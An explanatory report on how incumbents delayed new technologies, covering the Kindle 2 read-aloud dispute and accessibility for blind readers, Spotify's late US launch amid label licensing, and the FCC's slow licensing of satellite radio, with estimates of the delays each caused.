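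The coalition's case rested on how few other books these readers could get. Libraries for the blind offered 50,000 to 60,000 books, while the Kindle shop had more than 260,000. On 7 April over 200 people picketed the Guild's office in New York. *Fighting for the Right to Read* (Frye, 2009) gives the coalition's account of the negotiations. Aiken first proposed a register of disabled readers, who would receive a code to unlock the voice, and the Guild said this could be ready within weeks. The coalition refused because sighted customers did not have to prove anything before reading a book they had bought. Aiken then raised the possibility of charging extra for speaking e-books, and the coalition rejected that too.

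The Kindle's silent menus were also a barrier, because a blind person could not switch on the voice without help. In American Libraries' *Amazon Lets Publishers Silence Kindle Audio*, Barbara Mates, a Cleveland librarian, said a user would need some vision to work the controls. Amazon promised in March 2009 to fix this. The Kindle 3, released in August 2010, had spoken menus, according to the American Foundation for the Blind, but blind users still could not shop in the Kindle store on the device.

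The dispute at universities arose because the Kindle did not read its menus aloud. Several universities had begun using Kindles in class, and the National Federation of the Blind brought a lawsuit and complaints against them. The Justice Department then reached settlements in which universities agreed not to buy, require or recommend the Kindle DX, a larger model, until blind students could use it. In June 2010 a federal letter warned colleges in general against requiring inaccessible devices. Disability law gave the campaigners leverage over the universities, and through them over Amazon, but much less over the publishers. Speech Technology's *eBooks for the Visually Impaired* reported that, two years after the dispute began, publishers and the Guild had agreed "in principle" that books should be accessible to the blind, with no clear consequences.

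### The authors' case about audiobook income

Blount said the Guild was asking for "a fair share of the value that audio adds" (*Kindle 2 can read books aloud*, 2009), and that audiobook income helped to keep authors and publishers afloat. Authors could indeed lose sales, because a listener who was happy with the Kindle's voice in the car had no need to buy the audiobook as well.

Opponents replied that nobody would confuse the two products, because professional narrators interpret a text while the Kindle recited it in a flat voice. The novelist Cory Doctorow thought it absurd to accuse Amazon of trying to destroy a market in which it was a leading seller. Amazon expected the voice to introduce new customers to audiobooks. Neither side had sales figures to support its prediction, and Aiken conceded that the value of the new audio was unknown.

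The Guild's stronger point was about the future. It called the voice only "serviceable" but expected the software to improve rapidly, and it wanted the rule settled before synthetic voices became good enough to compete. The software did improve, but it took more than a decade to produce a voice that could pass for a narrator.

### Ways round the block

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids Americans to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for a lawful purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and since 2003 one of these has covered e-books that block reading aloud.

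The early versions applied only if every e-book edition of a title was blocked, a condition that remained in the rules reported by Cader (2010) in *New Copyright Exceptions Open the Door Somewhat on Text-to-Speech*. Knowledge Ecology International (2013) explained that the accessible edition might work only on a device the reader did not own. Choi and Fischer gave the example of *The Hunger Games*, Amazon's best-selling e-book in February 2012. The Kindle read it aloud, but Apple's bookshop did not sell it, and Amazon's iPad app could not read books aloud. A blind iPad owner therefore had to buy a Kindle as well.

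In October 2012 the Librarian dropped this condition. A disabled reader could break the lock on any lawfully obtained e-book, as long as the rightsholder received the normal price. The exemption has continued, but campaigners must reapply every three years.

The exemption is an awkward remedy. The law still bans distributing tools for breaking locks, and each reader has to find and install the software. The American Foundation for the Blind cautiously left the method out of its own filing. In 2012 publishers and other copyright owners argued that the record contained no evidence that anyone had used the exemption. By 2015 at least one user had been documented. Susan Kelmer, who prepared textbooks for disabled students at the University of Colorado, broke the locks when publishers ignored requests for an accessible copy.

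Screen readers, programs that speak whatever is on a computer or phone screen, did more for most people, and blind people already used them. By 2011 Amazon had released a PC version of the Kindle that worked with them, and Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, could read any title in Apple's own bookshop. Neither the Guild nor publishers tried to block VoiceOver. In May 2013 Amazon made its iPhone and iPad app work with VoiceOver, and its book pages came to list screen-reader support separately from text-to-speech. In August 2015, however, a blind student who followed Amazon's instructions could not read its "Print Replica" textbooks at all, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Inaccessibility of Kindle Ebooks* (2015).

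Courts and legislators also sided with disabled readers. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against the Authors Guild in its case against HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, and held that giving print-disabled people full digital access to books was fair use. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, goes further. It makes sellers responsible for ensuring that digital locks on e-books sold to consumers in the European Union do not block accessibility features, whereas the American exemption lets readers break the locks. The Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, and others can claim a disproportionate burden.

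### When the voice became good enough to sell

Amazon's Kindle app now includes Assistive Reader, which reads a book aloud and highlights the words as it goes. The product that the Guild feared is now sold separately, as audiobooks with an AI narrator. Apple began selling these in January 2023. Amazon opened a similar service to self-publishing authors in the United States that November, and Audible listed more than 40,000 of the resulting titles within about six months. In May 2025, Audible offered AI narration to publishers, with more than 100 voices in English, Spanish, French and Italian.

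AI-narrated audiobooks avoid the legal question that the Kindle raised in 2009. The Kindle's speech was not recorded, but an audiobook is a file that a company sells, so whoever makes it plainly needs the right to produce an audio edition. Authors and publishers therefore argue about whether their contracts allow AI narration. In 2023 the Guild issued a model clause forbidding a publisher to use an AI narrator without the author's written consent. Without such a clause, a publisher that has bought audio rights in general terms can argue that they cover AI narrators as well as human ones.

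A publisher may also want AI narration in cases where the Guild would once have expected it to block text-to-speech. In 2024 HarperCollins agreed to use synthetic voices from ElevenLabs for foreign-language audiobooks of older titles that it would not otherwise have recorded. Publishers switched off the Kindle's free voice, which earned them nothing, but have been more willing to use a synthetic voice when they own the recording.

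### How long each group waited

The Kindle 2 could read books aloud when it shipped, so the expected delay for its owners is zero. But blind readers could not operate the device alone until August 2010. Amazon's design caused those first 18 months of delay, and publishers' ability to turn off text-to-speech for individual titles made no difference to anyone who could not use the feature.

| Who waited | For what | From | Until | Length |
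|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind readers with an iPhone or iPad | Blocked Kindle titles | August 2010 | May 2013 | 33 months |
| Ordinary Kindle owners | Blocked Kindle titles | May 2009 | After early 2015 | At least 69 months |
| Audible listeners, self-published books | AI-narrated audiobooks | January 2023 | November 2023 | 10 months behind Apple |
| Audible listeners, publishers' books | AI-narrated audiobooks | January 2023 | May 2025 | 28 months behind Apple |

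Blind readers who owned only a Kindle waited longer than 33 months, since many novels were still inaccessible to them in the 2015 survey. Others may have waited less for some books because Bookshare could supply accessible copies, although it took several months to convert a printed book that Kindle owners could often buy on publication day.

The 69-month delay for ordinary readers is a minimum, because publishers could still switch off text-to-speech when the American Foundation for the Blind described the practice in early 2015. Weighted by the share of titles affected, the delay equals about 3 months of a complete block if publishers switched the feature off for 5% of titles throughout, and about 23 months if they did so for 33%. The 3-month figure fits the whole Kindle shop better, and the 23-month figure fits celebrated novels better.

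The gap between Apple and Audible has little to do with the Kindle dispute. Audible, Amazon's subsidiary, had its own rule requiring human narrators on its self-publishing service, and it also needed time to build its tools. Before about 2020, poor voice quality held back AI-narrated audiobooks more than any contract did, so the 14 years between the Kindle 2 and Amazon's first AI-narrated titles should not count as a delay caused by the Guild.

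## Music streaming: withholding the catalogue

Amazon gave way over the Kindle's read-aloud feature partly because publishers might have withheld their e-books. Record labels did withhold their music from Spotify, a Swedish service that lets listeners choose which songs to play. Europeans could use it from October 2008, but Americans had to wait until July 2011.

A streaming company, unlike the maker of a home recorder, does the copying itself. It keeps the recordings on its own computers and sends them to listeners, so it needs a licence from the labels before it launches. It also has to agree terms with the publishers and royalty collectors that manage the rights to the underlying songs.

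### Why each large label has a veto

Universal, Sony, Warner and EMI, known as the majors, sold most of America's recorded music in 2010. A record shop could survive a dispute with one of them, because a customer who could not find a Warner album might buy a Sony one instead. Streaming subscribers, by contrast, pay a single price for the whole catalogue and expect it to be complete.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined this in 2012, when it reviewed Universal's plan to buy EMI. *Statement of Bureau of Competition Director Richard A. Feinstein* (2012) reports that staff found considerable evidence that each leading on-demand service must carry every major's music to be competitive. The catalogues were more like parts of one product than rival products. A service therefore could not get a better price from EMI by threatening to license Sony's music instead, and any major, even the smallest,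 could spoil a launch by withholding its music.

A label's power to hold back a streaming service depends on which recordings it owns, not only on how many. In *Copyright and Innovation*, Randal Picker, a University of Chicago law professor, imagines the file-sharing service Napster offering only recordings at least 29 years old. He doubts that such a service would have mattered, because Napster's young users wanted current music. A label with a tenth of the market and several of this year's hits can do more damage by refusing a licence than the owner of a million old recordings.

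### From Napster to iTunes

Shawn Fanning released Napster in 1999. The program kept a central list of the songs on its users' computers and let them copy files from one another for free. Record labels sued, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in 2000, and an appeals court largely upheld it the next year. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, Napster had to filter out infringing songs with 100% success.

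Carrier (2013) notes in *Copyright and Innovation* that Napster and the record labels discussed a licence under which Napster would pay an upfront sum and then a monthly fee per user. They never reached an agreement. Napster shut down its network in July 2001 and later went bankrupt, while its users moved to imitators such as KaZaA and Morpheus.

In the summer of 2001, the five major labels still had not authorised any service that let people search a broad selection of their music and download songs. That December they opened two. Pressplay belonged to Sony and Universal and also carried EMI's music. MusicNet belonged to Warner, BMG, EMI and the software company RealNetworks, and carried only those three labels' music. Neither service had a full catalogue, because not every label had licensed its music to both. MusicNet's subscribers could not move songs to a portable player or burn them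 to a disc, and pressplay allowed this only for a limited number of songs on its most expensive plan. Few people subscribed to either service.

Independent services had to collect licences one at a time. EMI licensed its catalogue to Streamwaves, a subscription service, in 2000, but Universal did not sign until June 2002, according to the *Testimony of Gigi B. Sohn* (2012). Rhapsody began selling unlimited listening for a monthly fee in 2001. Apple opened its iTunes shop, which sold songs individually, in April 2003, and by that December several download shops offered music from all five major labels.

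The Justice Department investigated whether the labels were using pressplay and MusicNet to hold back online music. It closed the case on 23 December 2003, having found no evidence that the ventures harmed competition (*Statement by Assistant Attorney General R. Hewitt Pate*, 2003). Officials conceded that the poor quality of the first services gave some support to the suspicion, but they were reassured by the improvement since. The finding concerns the market in late 2003 and doesn't settle whether the labels had held online music back in 2001.

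Not all of the roughly four years between Napster and the iTunes Store should be counted as delay. Napster's popularity showed that the software worked and that people wanted it, but it didn't show that anyone could have run a licensed business on it in 1999. The labels also had trouble working out what they could license, because older contracts were vague about who owned which rights.

### Spotify's slipping launch date

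Daniel Ek, Spotify's co-founder and chief executive, told the BBC in May 2009 to expect an American launch by the end of that year or early in 2010. Resnikoff's *Spotify vs. USA* (2010) lists the later estimates. In February 2010 Ek promised a launch in a month or two. In March another executive promised a launch in the third quarter and said Spotify was buying server space in America. By September the date was "later this year".

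Ek blamed the delay in Spotify's US launch on the number of rightsholders, which included thousands of music publishers as well as the labels. In November 2010, sources told the Financial Times that Spotify might launch there without all four majors (Complete Music Update, *Spotify might launch in US without all the majors on board*, 2010). In January 2011, the Telegraph reported that Spotify had paused the talks because the labels wanted such high advance payments (The Next Web, *Spotify "might not launch in the US after all"*, 2011).

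The labels then signed one by one over about six months. Pham's *Spotify reportedly close to licensing deal with EMI in the U.S* gives the Sony and EMI market shares below. Sohn gives Warner's share and a combined 41% for Universal and EMI. Subtracting EMI's share leaves Universal with about 31%.

| Label | Share of American sales | When it signed |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | 28% | By February 2011 |
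| EMI | 10% | Between February and mid-April 2011 |
| Universal | About 31% | By mid-June 2011 |
| Warner | About 20% | The week of the launch, July 2011 |

Once Universal had signed, Spotify had licences from labels with almost 70% of American sales and from Merlin, which represented thousands of independent labels and artists. It could have opened without Warner but would have struggled to compete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify music service coming 'soon' to U.S* (2011). Spotify waited another month and opened in the United States on 14 July 2011.

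### Advances, guarantees and matching clauses

A streaming service usually pays a label a share of its income. To protect themselves in case that income was small, the labels got payments that did not depend on how well Spotify did.

An advance is money that the service pays before any listening takes place, and later royalties count against it. A minimum guarantee is the least the service must pay in total. If a service guarantees a label $10 million and its listeners generate only $6 million in royalties, the label still receives $10 million. The labels wanted high guarantees because they worried that too many Americans would use the free version heavily, according to a Telegraph report quoted in *Spotify wird auf absehbare Zeit nicht in den USA starten* (2011).

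Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify, which leaked four years later, provided for yearly advances totalling $42.5 million, as Engadget reported in *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015). If every label had asked for the same amount in proportion to its sales, the total would have been around $150 million. The other contracts are private, so outsiders can't check whether they did. Industry sources said that record companies typically kept such advances instead of sharing them with musicians.

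Sony's contract also had a most-favoured-nation clause, which guaranteed it advance rates as good as any competing label's. Such a clause makes it safer for a label to sign early, because a rival that holds out can't get better rates. It also raises the cost of signing the last label. If Warner had held out for rates 10% above Sony's, Spotify would have had to pay Warner the extra and also raise Sony's $42.5 million by 10%, or $4.25 million. When European regulators allowed Universal to buy EMI in 2012, they barred Universal from putting these clauses in its contracts with digital services, but only in Europe, according to Public Knowledge's *UMG & EMI Will Merge, Music Biz Gatekeepers Are Here To Stay*.

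The labels also took shares in Spotify. By its launch, the four majors and Merlin together owned 17% of the company, so they stood to gain from the service they had delayed.

### What Spotify gave up on free listening

Money was only part of the dispute. Spotify let Europeans listen free, with advertisements, hoping some would later pay for a version without them. In March 2010 it had more than 7 million users. About 320,000 of them, under 5%, paid 10 euros a month, so subscriptions brought in less than half a euro per user a month. An executive at a major label wanted 15% of listeners to subscribe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek hopes to bring music streaming service*.

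Edgar Bronfman Jr., the head of Warner, rejected free streaming services, telling analysts early in 2010 that they were "clearly not a net positive for the industry". The labels had let Spotify try free streaming in smaller markets, but the United States was the world's largest music market, and Americans were buying downloads.

In April 2011, with Sony and EMI signed and the other two major labels still negotiating, Spotify announced limits on free listening in Europe. From 1 May, free users could play each song only five times and listen for no more than 10 hours a month, although new users had six months without limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Spotify cuts free music access in apparent effort to appease labels* treated the limits as a concession in the American talks. Spotify did not describe them that way, and it had its own reasons to want more subscribers.

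The number of paying users rose from about 1 million at the start of the year to 1.6 million in July, or 16% of the 10 million who had registered. Universal signed about two months after the announcement and Warner a month later. Universal had been close to a deal for some time, so the limits may not have been what persuaded it, but Warner's agreement is harder to explain without them, given what Bronfman had said. Ek later said there was no reason for the order in which the labels signed, but he had just become their business partner when he said it.

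European listeners therefore seem to have lost unlimited free music partly because of a negotiation over a different market. The American free service included limits from the start. Invited users got six months of free listening, then the same limits of 10 hours and five plays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify buttons up deals with Warner Music*. Anyone who wanted more paid $4.99 a month on a computer or $9.99 to use a phone as well.

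### How much of the 33 months to count

The gross gap is 33 months, from October 2008 to July 2011. Ek gave the best reasons for discounting it in an interview for Gizmodo's *Why Did It Take So Long for Spotify to Come*, when the American service opened. He said that Spotify had begun looking seriously at the United States only a year earlier, because it wanted to prove itself in Europe first, and that he had never met anyone, except perhaps Apple, who could get music licences in less than six months.

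| When Spotify would have opened without the labels' resistance | Expected lag | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009, the earlier of Ek's first two forecasts | 14 months | 19 months |
| March 2010, the end of Ek's "early 2010" | 17 months | 16 months |
| January 2011, six months after Spotify's "serious" start | 27 months | 6 months |

The last row is the least convincing. Ek had been forecasting an American launch since May 2009, and in the same Gizmodo interview he mentioned 18 months of discussions, so they began by the start of 2010 at the latest. But start-ups are usually optimistic about launch dates, and Ek's forecasts may have left too little time even for friendly negotiations. A net delay of 12 to 18 months is a fair estimate.

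Some of that wait was Spotify's choice. Ek said the company could have launched at points in the final year but preferred to wait for a complete catalogue. A company that waits because a partial catalogue would sell badly is still waiting because of the missing label, so this time counts as part of the delay. However, the missing label's veto was commercial rather than legal.

Europe is an imperfect comparison too, because Spotify had opened in only seven countries there and was still absent from Germany in January 2011. Deezer, a similar service, was available in 81 countries by June 2012 but not in the United States, and one of its executives said that the price of entering was very high. Sohn cited Deezer while arguing against Universal's purchase of EMI, so she had a reason to choose it, but the example suggests that Spotify was not the only service that had difficulty entering the United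 States.

The delay was also narrower than it looks, because Americans willing to pay had been able to stream songs on demand since Rhapsody opened in 2001. By 2011 they could also choose MOG, Rdio, Napster (by then a licensed service that had bought the old name) and others, each with 8 to 12 million songs, compared with Spotify's 15 million. About 2 million Americans paid for such a service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify's U.S. debut looks harder as music services proliferate*, twice as many as paid for Spotify in Europe. These rivals offered free trials of a few days or weeks.

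The net delay was therefore close to zero for paying customers and 12 to 18 months for people who wanted to choose songs for free, though they could watch many free music videos on YouTube. However, most of Spotify's European users did not pay, so the free version was the part of the service that most people wanted.

### Did Apple slow it down?

In October 2010 CNET reported that Apple executives had told the labels they doubted Spotify's model could ever make much money. Apple was reportedly arguing that a free service would undermine digital sales, which its iTunes shop dominated. MacRumors' *Apple Trying to Torpedo Spotify's U.S. Launch?* (2010) noted that the account came from two people with knowledge of the discussions.

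Sean Parker, a co-founder of Napster and by then a Spotify director, went further at a dinner for the American launch and accused Apple of manoeuvring behind the scenes to keep Spotify out, as Elmer-DeWitt (2015) recalled in *Why Apple and Spotify hate each other*. Sven Carlsson, who co-wrote a history of Spotify, also put much of the blame on pressure from Apple. He told Cult of Mac that Apple then had about 80% of American digital music distribution. He could not verify Ek's story of a phone call from Steve Jobs.

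Apple was repeating a worry that the labels already had. Spotify's talks with them were already months late by the time of the reported meetings, and Bronfman had publicly dismissed free streaming long before then. A label that earned most of its digital income through Apple's store would still listen to Apple, so the meetings may have delayed Spotify by some months. But nobody has produced a document or a named witness from a label to show that they did.

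### Internet radio, which needed no permission

Section 114 of the U.S. Code's copyright title gives streaming services a statutory licence if listeners cannot choose the song. The service must notify the Copyright Office, follow the licence's conditions and pay a fee, which a panel of royalty judges sets if the two sides cannot agree. SoundExchange collects the money and divides it equally between the owners of the recordings and the performers.

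The conditions keep the service close to ordinary radio. In any three hours it may play no more than three tracks from one album or four by one artist, and it may not publish its playlist in advance. A listener can name a favourite band and hear similar music, but cannot request a particular song.

Pandora built its business on this licence. In mid-2011 it had 34 million listeners a month, most of them listening free, while Spotify was still negotiating with Warner. Both companies wanted to offer Americans free music funded by advertising and needed recordings from the same four major labels. The main legal difference was whether the listener could pick the song. The two companies offer about as close to a controlled comparison as this subject allows, although their products differed and Pandora had started earlier.

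Picker points out that Congress had used statutory licences before, first when it feared that the Aeolian company would monopolise piano rolls and later to help cable television develop. Under such a licence copyright owners cannot refuse permission, but the two sides can still disagree about the fee, which may be more than a service can afford. In 2007 the royalty judges raised the internet radio rates so steeply that Pandora warned it might have to close. It survived because Congress let the two sides negotiate a discount, which they agreed in 2009.

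### Carrier's interviews and the labels' reply

Spotify was large enough to keep negotiating for two years, but smaller companies may have given up. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, looked for such companies in 31 interviews. According to the abstract of his study, reproduced in Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*, the Napster decision reduced innovation and produced a venture capital "wasteland".

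His interviewees described how this happened. Statutory damages were counted per song, so any lawsuit could put a company out of business. Labels threatened to sue founders and investors personally, and one interviewee recalled a warning that the defence alone would cost $15 million to $20 million. Another company offered the labels a blank cheque and concluded that they "just wanted us dead". Interviewees also said that labels demanded such large advances and guarantees from the companies they did license that those companies failed.

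Steven Marks, the record industry's lawyer, replied that more than 500 digital music services existed by 2013, ten times as many as a decade before. He wrote that American digital revenue had passed $4 billion in 2012, up from less than $200 million nine years earlier, and that venture investment in media and entertainment grew by more than half after the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, another file-sharing company, in 2005.

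These figures prove little. The sales comparison starts in 2003, the year the iTunes Store opened, so almost any record of digital sales from then would show very large growth. The investment figure is the sector's share of all venture capital, which rose from 4.6% to 7.1%, and a share can rise while the amount invested stays flat. Carrier replied that the sector also included films, television sets and sports facilities, and that the money Marks cited for 2011 and 2012 came after the "lost decade" his own interviewees had described.

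Carrier's evidence has weaknesses too. Several of his interviewees had run companies that the labels sued, including the founder of MP3tunes and a former chief executive of Napster, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*. He did the interviews under a Google Research Award, as he states in *SOPA, PIPA, ACTA, TPP* (2013), and Google's YouTube had faced a copyright claim worth up to $24 billion. He kept the quotations anonymous, so readers cannot tell which came from people with a grievance. However, 28 of the 31 interviewees confirmed their quotations, and the law review checked those of the other three against recordings.

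Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what people feared and how they were threatened. They are most persuasive when someone speaks against his own side's interest. One label official admitted that when the law was unclear he would defend "the most aggressive interpretation" of his rights, and that the lack of clarity was holding back innovation. Carrier also interviewed the former head of the Recording Industry Association of America and several senior label executives, so his evidence does not come only from the losing side.

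The evidence is much weaker on how much investment the Napster ruling prevented. The dot-com bubble burst in the year of the injunction, and investors abandoned internet companies of every kind. A venture capitalist who stopped funding music in 2001 might sincerely blame the ruling even if they would have stopped without it. Separating the two causes would require comparing digital music with internet businesses that faced no copyright suits.

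The interviewees could only guess what would have happened if Napster had won. Marks argued that a victorious Napster would have had no reason to pay for licences. People from the technology companies, the investors and the labels told Carrier that a Napster victory would have forced the two sides to make a deal. Marks's argument about Napster's own incentives is stronger, though the labels could have competed with Napster by selling better downloads.

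One founder told Carrier that his company had been "Spotify five years ago" and had "based everything on the law", but that the industry association telephoned after every press release and a personal lawsuit followed. If that is right, licensed free streaming was close to deployable well before October 2008, and Spotify's 33-month delay leaves out the earlier part of the wait. Because the company is anonymous, nobody can check when it launched or whether its service worked.

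## Satellite radio: opposing a competitor's government licence

A company that wanted to broadcast music from satellites to car radios needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that decides who may use which radio frequencies. The local AM and FM stations it threatened had no rights they could withhold to block it, as the record labels had with Spotify in the United States. Their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), therefore lobbied the FCC to postpone the newcomers and limit what they could sell.

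Only the FCC could keep satellite radio off the air, so this was not strictly a private restriction. But the stations had the same motive as the labels, and the wait was much longer. CD Radio, later renamed Sirius, asked for frequencies in May 1990. Its rival XM opened the first American service in September 2001, 11 years and 4 months later.

### Seven years to a licence

CD Radio wanted to broadcast CD-quality sound nationwide by satellite, with ground transmitters to fill gaps in reception. According to the FCC's *Public Notice* (1990), the company first asked for the frequencies between 1470 and 1530 megahertz. Aircraft makers were already using these to receive instrument readings from test flights. Their coordinating council, AFTRCC, whose members included Boeing and Lockheed, asked the FCC to reject the application (*Petition to Deny*, 1990). The aircraft makers had no stake in the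 radio business and were protecting frequencies they used every day.

CD Radio therefore needed another band, which required an international agreement. In February 1992 a world conference set aside 2310 to 2360 MHz for satellite radio in the United States. That November the FCC proposed to adopt this band, which meant moving the flight-test users already there. It gave other companies until 15 December to apply. Five applied and two withdrew, leaving CD Radio with three rivals: Primosphere, Digital Satellite Broadcasting and American Mobile Radio, the future XM.

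By late 1993 the four applicants believed they could all share the band. A year later the FCC had still not allocated it, and CD Radio's *Supplemental Comments* (1994) warned that a Canadian-European system might launch a satellite as soon as 1998. The FCC allocated the band in January 1995. By then the opponents were mainly existing broadcasters, according to the FCC's *New Digital Audio Radio Services* (1995). Some wanted no satellite radio at all, and others wanted the FCC to explore digital options for ground stations first.

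In June 1995 the FCC proposed licensing rules for satellite radio and asked for detailed evidence of the likely harm to local stations. More than a hundred station owners and operators wrote to oppose the service, and members of Congress also objected in May 1996.

Congress then changed the plan for a different reason, with a 1996 spending law that required the FCC to open half the band to other services and auction it. The FCC had 25 MHz left for satellite radio and concluded that each system needed at least 12.5 MHz, so it could issue only two licences.

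The four applicants now had to compete for the licences. They had all applied before Congress gave the FCC the power to hold auctions, and in *Separate Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1995), one commissioner had already called it inequitable to do anything but grant their applications. The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, wanted an auction open to any company. His saying so in a speech in February 1997 unsettled CD Radio's share price, according to Satellite Today's *FCC Chairman Calls for Public Interest Requirement for DARS, LMDS* (1997). The commissioners split two to two, and Hundt gave way to avoid delaying the service further.

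The FCC adopted its rules on 3 March 1997 and held the auction at the start of April. CD Radio won one licence for $83.3 million and American Mobile Radio won the other for $89.9 million (Behrens, 1997, *Race for digital radio is uphill from here*).

### The broadcasters' case

Local stations argued that popular programmes paid for their local news and public-affairs coverage. They said a national service would take listeners and advertising from them and could not replace the local programmes that disappeared as a result. They also said small-town stations would suffer most. *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a law blog, quotes the NAB's claim to the FCC in 1995: "Adding a new service would likely decrease the overall service to the public."

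The NAB wanted the FCC to ban advertising on satellite radio and to delay the service until AM and FM stations could also broadcast digitally. It also proposed dividing the band into 5 MHz blocks. This would have allowed more competitors, but the applicants replied that nobody could attract an audience with so few channels.

Quello took the concern about local stations seriously because of an earlier FCC decision. In 1983 the commission had made room for new FM stations to give small markets more choice. Some station owners in those markets complained that the new stations weakened existing ones and reduced local programming. Quello feared that satellite radio could do the same on a larger scale.

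American law requires anyone who opposes a new communications technology to prove that it is contrary to the public interest. The FCC's *Establishment of Rules and Policies for the Digital Audio Radio Satellite Service* (1997) explains why the broadcasters failed to do so. A survey by the National Association of Broadcasters predicted that listening to local radio would fall by 11.6%. But the survey ignored the cost of a receiver, which CD Radio put at $300, and assumed a subscription fee half the one CD Radio planned. Even so, 80% of respondents expected to listen to local radio as much as before.

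Estimates of how much satellite radio would reduce stations' profits ranged from 2.1–3.5% in one study to 52–122% in another. The FCC thought the higher study overestimated the harm, partly because it ignored how slowly people would buy receivers. Six years after car CD players appeared, only 3.2% of cars had one, so the FCC expected satellite receivers to reach roughly 4% of the places where people listened to radio by about 2005. That forecast proved good, since the two services had about 9 million subscribers at the end of 2005, equal to 4–5% of the country's 200 million cars and trucks.

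The FCC also noted that local stations earned only 18% of their advertising revenue from national advertising, and it had no evidence that satellite companies could compete for the rest. It refused to ban advertising on satellite radio because a ban would force the companies to charge listeners, and it doubted that it could lawfully impose one just to protect existing stations' income.

Local stations had also weakened their own argument by using satellites to replace local programmes. In *Beyond the Terrestrial*, Russo and Kirkpatrick describe how the Satellite Music Network began selling stations round-the-clock programming in the early 1980s for less than $1,000 a month. One of its executives boasted that a station needed only a sales department and "a production guy". Most stations still produced their own shows for commuting hours.

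Stuart Benjamin, a Duke University professor who studies broadcast regulation, said economists "just don't take a lot of those arguments seriously". Economists usually object that a competitor's lost profit is not a loss to the public, because listeners who switch are choosing something they prefer. The FCC made the same point when it said that the public interest meant protecting "competition, not competitors".

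Economics provides some support for the broadcasters' case. A new service can cost more than it adds if it mostly takes listeners from existing stations. Listeners also do not pay directly for local news, so a station may close even though its community values it. To justify a delay, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) needed to show that satellite radio would close many such stations, and its evidence did not show this.

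Behrens reported that laboratory tests of the broadcasters' favoured system had gone badly, and the FCC did not authorise digital AM and FM until October 2002. If the FCC had agreed to wait until then to license satellite radio, a company that took four years to build its system would have started service in late 2006, five years after XM did.

### Four years to build the service

After the auction, the companies had to raise money, build and launch satellites, and get receivers into shops. The FCC's rules gave them a year to begin construction and four years to put a first satellite into operation. CD Radio made its final payment in October 1997, when the FCC was ready to grant its licence. XM began service 47 months later.

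Behrens estimated that starting a service would cost about $500 million, but the cost turned out to be far higher. Eisenmann and Brown (2002), in *Satellite Radio*, a Harvard Business School case study revised in 2003, put capital spending by September of that year at over $900 million for XM and over $1 billion for Sirius. CD Radio had raised only $4.4 million when it first sold shares to the public in 1994.

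XM raised $250 million from companies and investors in 1999. Clear Channel, the largest owner of American radio stations, invested $75 million, more than General Motors did. It later supplied some of XM's programmes and sold advertising for the service. Like the record labels that took shares in Spotify, Clear Channel stood to gain from a service that threatened its main business.

XM launched its two satellites in 2001 and began service in Dallas and San Diego that September, after a short delay because of the 11 September attacks. It was available nationwide by November. Sirius had been ahead, but faults in receiver chips made by Lucent delayed it, according to Next TV's *Satellite radio gets Sirius*. Sirius began service in four cities in February 2002 and nationwide on 1 July.

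### How much delay the broadcasters caused

The broadcasters can have caused delay only before the auction, and other problems took up much of that time too.

| Period | Months | What took the time | Months to charge to broadcasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1990 to November 1992 | 30 | Flight-test users' objection, world conference | 0 |
| November 1992 to January 1995 | 26 | Moving flight-test users, broadcasters' objections | 0 to 12 |
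| January 1995 to April 1997 | 27 | Inquiry into harm to local stations, talks with Canada, Congress's change to the band, auction dispute | 6 to 14 |
| April 1997 to September 2001 | 53 | Finance, satellites, receivers | 0 |

The figures in the last column are estimates, because the FCC dealt with several problems at once and did not record how long each one took. The low figure for the second period assumes that moving the flight-test users would have taken until January 1995 anyway. The high figure for the third period assumes that without the inquiry into harm to local stations, the FCC would have adopted its rules in early 1996. The total is between 6 and 26 months, or at most a fifth of the whole wait.

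Motorola's Iridium satellite telephone system offers a rough comparison. Like CD Radio, it needed frequencies from the 1992 conference, but it did not threaten local radio stations. Motorola applied in December 1990 and received its licence in January 1995, after 50 months, while CD Radio waited 89 months. The 39-month difference is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by broadcasters, because CD Radio also went through an auction and lost half its band. Iridium took another 45 months to start service, about as long as XM, so XM's wait after licensing was not unusual.

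An earlier licence might not have brought the service forward by the same number of months. CD Radio would have had to find investors sooner, for a product that nobody had yet sold in the United States. The technology also improved during the wait. On average, the four applicants added seven channels to their original plans while cutting the spectrum they needed by 14 MHz.

Lobbying a licensing body is easier than enforcing a right, because anyone can file an objection. But the objector has to persuade officials who must publish their reasons. Warner could refuse Spotify without explaining itself, whereas the NAB had to submit its survey to the FCC, where its rivals could attack it. The FCC rejected both of the NAB's main requests, the ban on advertising and the wait for digital AM and FM.

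The stations still gained from the procedure, because satellite companies could not broadcast until the FCC decided. During the wait, Congress passed a law that took away half the band. If the FCC had adopted its rules by early 1996, all four applicants might have received licences before the law passed. The NAB had not asked for the law, but its members ended up with two satellite competitors instead of four.

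### Repeaters, traffic reports and a merger

Tall buildings and tunnels block satellite signals, so XM and Sirius installed repeaters, ground transmitters that rebroadcast the signal. XM used about 800 and Sirius about 90. Stereophile's *Satellite Radio Faces Many Obstacles* reported that the NAB's president, Eddie Fritts, called the repeaters "a crutch for a technology that is not up to the task". The NAB feared that the companies would use repeaters to broadcast different programmes in each city. XM had applied for a patent on a way to insert local programmes but denied that it planned to do so.

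AT&T Wireless and BellSouth also objected to the repeaters because they expected interference with their own wireless services. XM and Sirius themselves asked the FCC to make Fusion Lighting redesign its energy-saving lamps, whose microwaves could jam satellite radios up to a mile away. Fusion offered to reduce the emissions by 95%, but the satellite companies wanted a 99.9% reduction.

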